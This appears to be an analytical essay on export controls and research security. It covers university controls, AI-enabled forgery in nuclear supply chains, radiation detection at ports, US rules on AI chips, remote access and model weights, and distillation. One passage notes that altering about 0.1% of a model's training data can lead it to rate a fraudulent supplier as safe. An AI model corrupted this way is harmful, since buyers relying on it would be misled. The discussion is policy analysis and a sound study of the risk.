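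Chung and colleagues accept that security and academic freedom conflict but argue that universities can manage this. They recommend that academics help design the controls and that staff separate controlled information as precisely as they can, so that the rest can circulate freely. Where a security measure would obstruct research, staff may be able to relax it and strengthen another. Separating information works well when the sensitive part is the location of a radioactive source, but it is much harder when the sensitive part is the science itself. American biosecurity advisers at first wanted Fouchier to publish without his methods, which would have left other scientists unable to check or build on the work. They changed their minds after reading a revised manuscript that explained the risks more fully.

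Governments are now revising this compromise. A 2024 recommendation by the Council of the European Union on research security endorses academic freedom and self-governance, but also asks member states to adopt measures on intangible transfers. It also covers foreign interference and unethical uses of research, which go beyond the traditional aims of export control. Héau (2025) writes in *The EU Research Security Initiative* that combining research security with export controls could raise awareness of the controls in universities, but could also make them harder to apply because the two have different purposes. In the United States, the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) sees signs that the government may narrow the exemption for fundamental research when a project or collaborator presents a high security risk. Compliance offices such as those at Georgia Tech and Purdue would then have to control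 some projects that are now exempt.

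## Hobbs on AI in supply chains, and the control of AI models and chips

A compliance office knows a foreign partner mostly through documents, such as a company profile or a statement of what the goods are for, and AI makes convincing documents easier to produce. *Counterfeiting, Artificial Intelligence, and Supply Chains in the Nuclear Sector* (2025), by Hobbs and Zoha Naser, a research assistant at King's, examines what this means for nuclear plants and their suppliers. The paper is about buying parts, but export licensing depends on the same kinds of paperwork.

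### Counterfeit parts and forged papers

A counterfeit part looks genuine but does not meet the standard its seller claims for it. In 2006, counterfeit steel steam pipes burst at a Chinese nuclear power plant and killed two workers. A US government audit in 1990 found confirmed or suspected counterfeit or substandard parts at more than 60% of operating US nuclear plants. In a survey that Hobbs and Naser ran in September 2024, over 40% of respondents from the nuclear industry had seen attempts to get counterfeits into their organisations. The paper does not give the number of respondents, and people who have encountered the problem may be more likely to answer, so the survey is poor evidence of how common such attempts are.

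Hobbs and Naser expect AI to help counterfeiters look legitimate by inventing staff for a company or producing false test data and certificates. Their cases show that such deceptions work. AOG Technics sold fraudulent aircraft parts to suppliers of large airlines, or to the airlines themselves, until it was exposed in 2023, and several of its executives had fake LinkedIn accounts. Forged or falsified quality records also got past checks in the nuclear industries of South Korea, France and Britain. Hobbs and Naser state that none of the nuclear cases involved AI and that the AOG case apparently didn't either. The publisher's announcement, VCDNP's *Expert Papers* (2025), wrongly describes the paper's cases of falsified documents as enhanced by AI.

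Hobbs and Naser also worry about what employees enter into AI tools. In April 2023, Samsung staff put source code and internal meeting documents into ChatGPT, and the material leaked. They point out that the route and timing of a nuclear shipment could leak in the same way, as could a list of obsolete parts that a plant is struggling to replace, which a counterfeiter could use to decide what to offer. In a companion report, *Nuclear Security and the Nuclear Supply Chain*, Case Lackner and Zarka (2025) add that AI systems at nuclear facilities may process export-controlled data. An engineer who pastes a controlled drawing into a chatbot could therefore make an unlicensed export if the provider's staff abroad can read it.

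AI can help buyers too. Hobbs and Naser cite a 2021 McKinsey study in which only 2% of companies could map their suppliers beyond the second tier. The American company Altana uses customs declarations, shipping information and other records to fill in such maps. The Israeli company Cybord compares images of electronic components with records of genuine and counterfeit ones. Much of the evidence for these tools comes from the companies that sell them. Someone who tampers with a model's training data might also get it to rate a fraudulent supplier as safe, and Hobbs and Naser cite a claim that altering as little as 0.1% of the data can significantly change a model's decisions.

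Hobbs and Naser recommend that people always review decisions about suppliers, and that staff make additional checks on test and certification data for critical parts. They also recommend that plants introduce AI gradually, train ordinary users to recognise misleading outputs, and set clear rules on what data employees may share with outside providers. They recognise that human review can also fail. The tool saves little time if staff must approve every step, but staff who trust it too much may stop noticing its mistakes and lose the ability to inspect parts themselves.

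For export controls, the most worrying forgery is one that misleads the seller about the buyer. Checking names against a list of restricted buyers would not have exposed Wentong Cai's request on university letterhead, nor would it expose a newly invented company. Exporters need evidence from sources other than the buyer, such as a site visit, a tax record or a call to a phone number they found themselves.

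### Checking a cargo against its papers

Radiation detectors at ports can provide that kind of independent evidence, but they also react to harmless cargo such as fertiliser, ceramics and granite, which are slightly radioactive. *Data Science in Support of Radiation Detection for Border Monitoring* (Hobbs, McBurney and Oliver, 2020) cites an American estimate that such cargo sets off an alarm for 1.66% of containers at seaports. At Shanghai, which handles over 100,000 containers a day, that would be about 1,800 alarms daily. Some ports respond by making the detectors less sensitive, which could let shielded uranium through.

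Hobbs and colleagues tried to identify cargo from the shape of the radiation curve recorded as a container passes the detector. Containers in their data took between 5.2 and 33.8 seconds to pass, so identical loads could produce curves of very different lengths. Dynamic time warping stretches or compresses the curves until their peaks and troughs line up, and calculates the average remaining gap between them. In a trial with five alarms, the three fertiliser loads differed from one another by 0.32 to 0.55, but from ceramics and clay by at least 1.23.

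The full dataset had 720 usable alarms from ports in three countries. The researchers analysed each traffic lane separately because local conditions affect the readings, which left 153 alarms in the busiest lane. The method tended to group similar cargoes, though imperfectly. Hobbs and colleagues call the study exploratory and did not test the method on uranium or any other threat material. In practice, officials would compare the method's result with the shipping manifest and inspect the container if the two disagreed.

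Border detectors cannot detect the transfer of a file. Neither paper takes a position on whether governments should license exports of AI models or chips, so applying Hobbs's ideas to that question goes beyond his stated views.

### Chips and remote access

The parts of an AI system can cross a border separately. Chips are goods, model weights and code are files, and the skill of training a model is knowledge. A foreign customer can also rent chips without taking delivery, or train one model on another's answers.

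Export controls suit chips best because a control list can define them by performance, exporters seek a licence before shipping them, and customs officers can inspect shipments. But American policy on who may buy them has changed often. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs most dual-use export controls, changed it again in January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* ended the presumption that the government would refuse licences to send Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China and Macau. Officials now consider each application on its merits if the chips meet certain conditions.

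Until recently, a Chinese company that could not import a chip could often rent one in a third country. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, calls this a loophole and reports on Megaspeed International, a data centre company in Singapore that is suspected of selling such access to Chinese companies. In May 2025, Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) had already reported that officials were preparing guidance warning of the possible consequences of letting American chips be used to train Chinese AI models.

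A licence requirement followed on 19 November 2026. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), it is meant to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around the limits on shipping chips. ("Super intelligence" is now the US government's official term for AI.) The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk of diversion. American-owned companies there are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements.

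The rule restricts remote access to computing power by controlling exports of chips to data centres. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that adds up the capacity of the chips. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by splitting a customer's work between them. If a data centre takes on such customers later, the change of use also needs a licence. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get one. Commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops,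 are exempt.

This gives remote access a measurable threshold, but the data centre's own staff are best placed to notice a breach, and their employer earns money from the customer. The rule requires thorough checks on customers, including their indirect ownership. Hobbs and Naser's concerns about forged identities apply here, since a Chinese company could rent through a front company with an invented history. A data centre could use supply chain mapping tools to look for the real owner, with a person reviewing the result. It also has more opportunities to discover that something is wrong than a chip exporter does, because it has a continuing relationship with the customer, while the exporter may never hear from the buyer again.

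### The rule on model weights

The US government briefly had a specific control on model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which the outgoing Biden administration issued in January 2025, covered the weights of certain advanced closed models, meaning those whose developers do not publish the weights. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* gives the number of the control list entry as 4E091. Category 4 of the list covers computers, and E marks technology.

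The control applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that it exempted open-weight models, and closed models less powerful than the best open ones, even if they exceeded the threshold. Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could export controlled weights without an individual licence, except to countries under an arms embargo. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), cloud computing providers risked aiding a violation if a customer trained a controlled model on their chips and exported it unlawfully, so they were supposed to ask about the customer's plans.

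Companies never had to comply with the rule, because the Trump administration announced two days before the compliance date of 15 May 2025 that it would not enforce it. The rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concluded in May that the rule was still legally in effect, and that the announcement was itself a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress. The November 2026 rule then formally rescinded the earlier rule and, as Morrison Foerster note, deleted entry 4E091. As of December 2026, American law controls advanced chips and some remote use of them, but it no longer has an entry for the weights of advanced AI models.

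Weights are nevertheless easier to define than much of the technology on control lists. A developer can estimate how many operations a training run used more easily than a scientist can decide which part of a process is "required" for a listed performance level. Few organisations train models that large, so officials could deal with each one directly. But the definition is based on how much computation was used to train a model rather than on what the model can do. The converter in the British guidance, by contrast, is listed because of the temperatures it can withstand. A smaller model trained for a dangerous specialism might fall below the threshold and still be more useful to a weapons programme than a large general one.

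### Whether to control weights

The Biden administration included model weights in the rule to reduce the national security risks of spreading advanced AI. There is a good argument for treating weights more strictly than most technical data, which is of limited use without tacit knowledge. A recipient of weights needs suitable chips and some engineering skill to run the model, but does not have to repeat the training. Most of the value of a weights file therefore goes with the copy, much as it does with a floor plan or a delivery schedule. If the government controls chips because of the models they can train, it is inconsistent to let the finished models be exported freely.

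The Trump administration opposed the whole rule. In the passages GAO quotes, the Commerce Department called the rule's policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and said that dropping it would help keep the United States at the forefront of AI. Nvidia also opposed the rule, and Morrison Foerster describes protests from industry and allied governments. These objections do not settle whether model weights should be controlled, because the rule also set up worldwide licensing for chips, which directly affected Nvidia's sales and other countries' access to chips. A government could drop the chip licensing and keep the entry for weights.

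A more direct objection is that a licence does little if a foreign buyer can download a comparable model. The 2025 rule dealt with this by exempting closed models weaker than the best open ones. That was sensible, but it meant that developers of open models, including foreign developers, would determine how much the American control covered. The rule could at most delay access to closed models stronger than the best open ones.

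Export controls also do not cover theft, which other laws address. The 2025 rule would have required strict security for the most advanced American weights stored abroad. Stewart's proposed security duty would also cover firms that never export. The case for that is especially strong for weights, because a thief gets the same file from a server in California as from one overseas. Governments could impose such a duty without deciding which exports to license.

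Training know-how would be harder to license than weights. It includes how to make decisions about data and rescue a failing run, which engineers learn partly by doing. A control list entry that covered everything useful for training large models would also cover ordinary university teaching, while a narrow one would miss most of what an experienced engineer knows. That engineer could share the knowledge in conversation or by taking a job abroad, and the employer might not detect the transfer.

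### A university shares a fine-tuned model

Export law can apply to a model even without a control list entry for weights. Suppose a British laboratory fine-tunes an open-weight model (trains it further) on its own unpublished records of carbon fibre production. It plans to send the new weights and the training code to a partner abroad.

If the records cover only ordinary fibre below the control thresholds, the list probably does not restrict the transfer. If they include the treatment step that alone gives a listed fibre its performance, the weights may contain controlled technology. Nobody can find that step by reading the numbers in the file. The team can question the model, and if it describes the step, the weights contain it. If it doesn't, a different question might still elicit it, so it is safer to classify the weights by the most sensitive data used to train them. The team should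 check the code separately, since a general training script reveals little about carbon fibre but one that includes the furnace settings might reveal a lot.

The end-use controls apply even if the model covers only ordinary fibre. The exemption for basic research is unlikely to apply, because improving a production process is a practical aim.

The university's usual controls might miss all this. Checks at the proposal and funding stages come too early if a team decides to fine-tune a model later. Export control coordinators like Georgia Tech's are more likely to hear about it. A technology control plan could then specify who may hold the weights as well as the original data. Or the laboratory could keep the weights and let the partner query the model remotely. Answers containing controlled technology would still need a licence, but the laboratory could log them and end access when the licence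 expired, neither of which it can reliably do once the partner has the weights.

Suppose the laboratory instead posts the same weights on a public website. As with a research paper, it might need a licence to send them to one partner but not to publish them. The end-use controls and Imperial College London's warning about publishing to get around the rules would still matter. Case Lackner and Zarka note that open weights let users, including malicious ones, adapt a model to specific tasks. Public release therefore spreads the risk much further than the private transfer, and the laboratory cannot undo the release.

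The strongest protection at this stage is a review before release, like the one at King's. The review should happen before fine-tuning starts, because removing one process from a trained model is harder than deleting a room number from an article and may mean retraining the model without the relevant records. A mistake in the website's settings could also expose a private model, much as Georgia Tech's staff made the restricted course slides public.

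### Distillation

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. A foreign company can open an account with an AI provider, ask a very large number of questions and use the answers as training data. The stronger model's weights never leave the provider, so even the 2025 rule's control on exporting weights would not have applied.

It is hard to see what a control list could define here. Most of the answers would be ordinary text or code, and a student doing homework may get the same answer as a company building a rival model. Existing law can apply to an answer that contains controlled technology, but it would not cover the rest. Requiring a licence for every foreign account would catch vast numbers of harmless customers. Requiring one only for distillation would depend on customers declaring it, and those trying to hide it would not.

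The provider is the only party likely to notice the copying. It can look for unusual volumes of questions or many accounts asking similar things, and it can check who owns the accounts. A determined customer can spread its questions across intermediaries and false identities, so the provider faces the same problem with forged papers as a data centre renting out chips. Unlike an exporter of weights, however, the provider can close an account while the copying is still under way.
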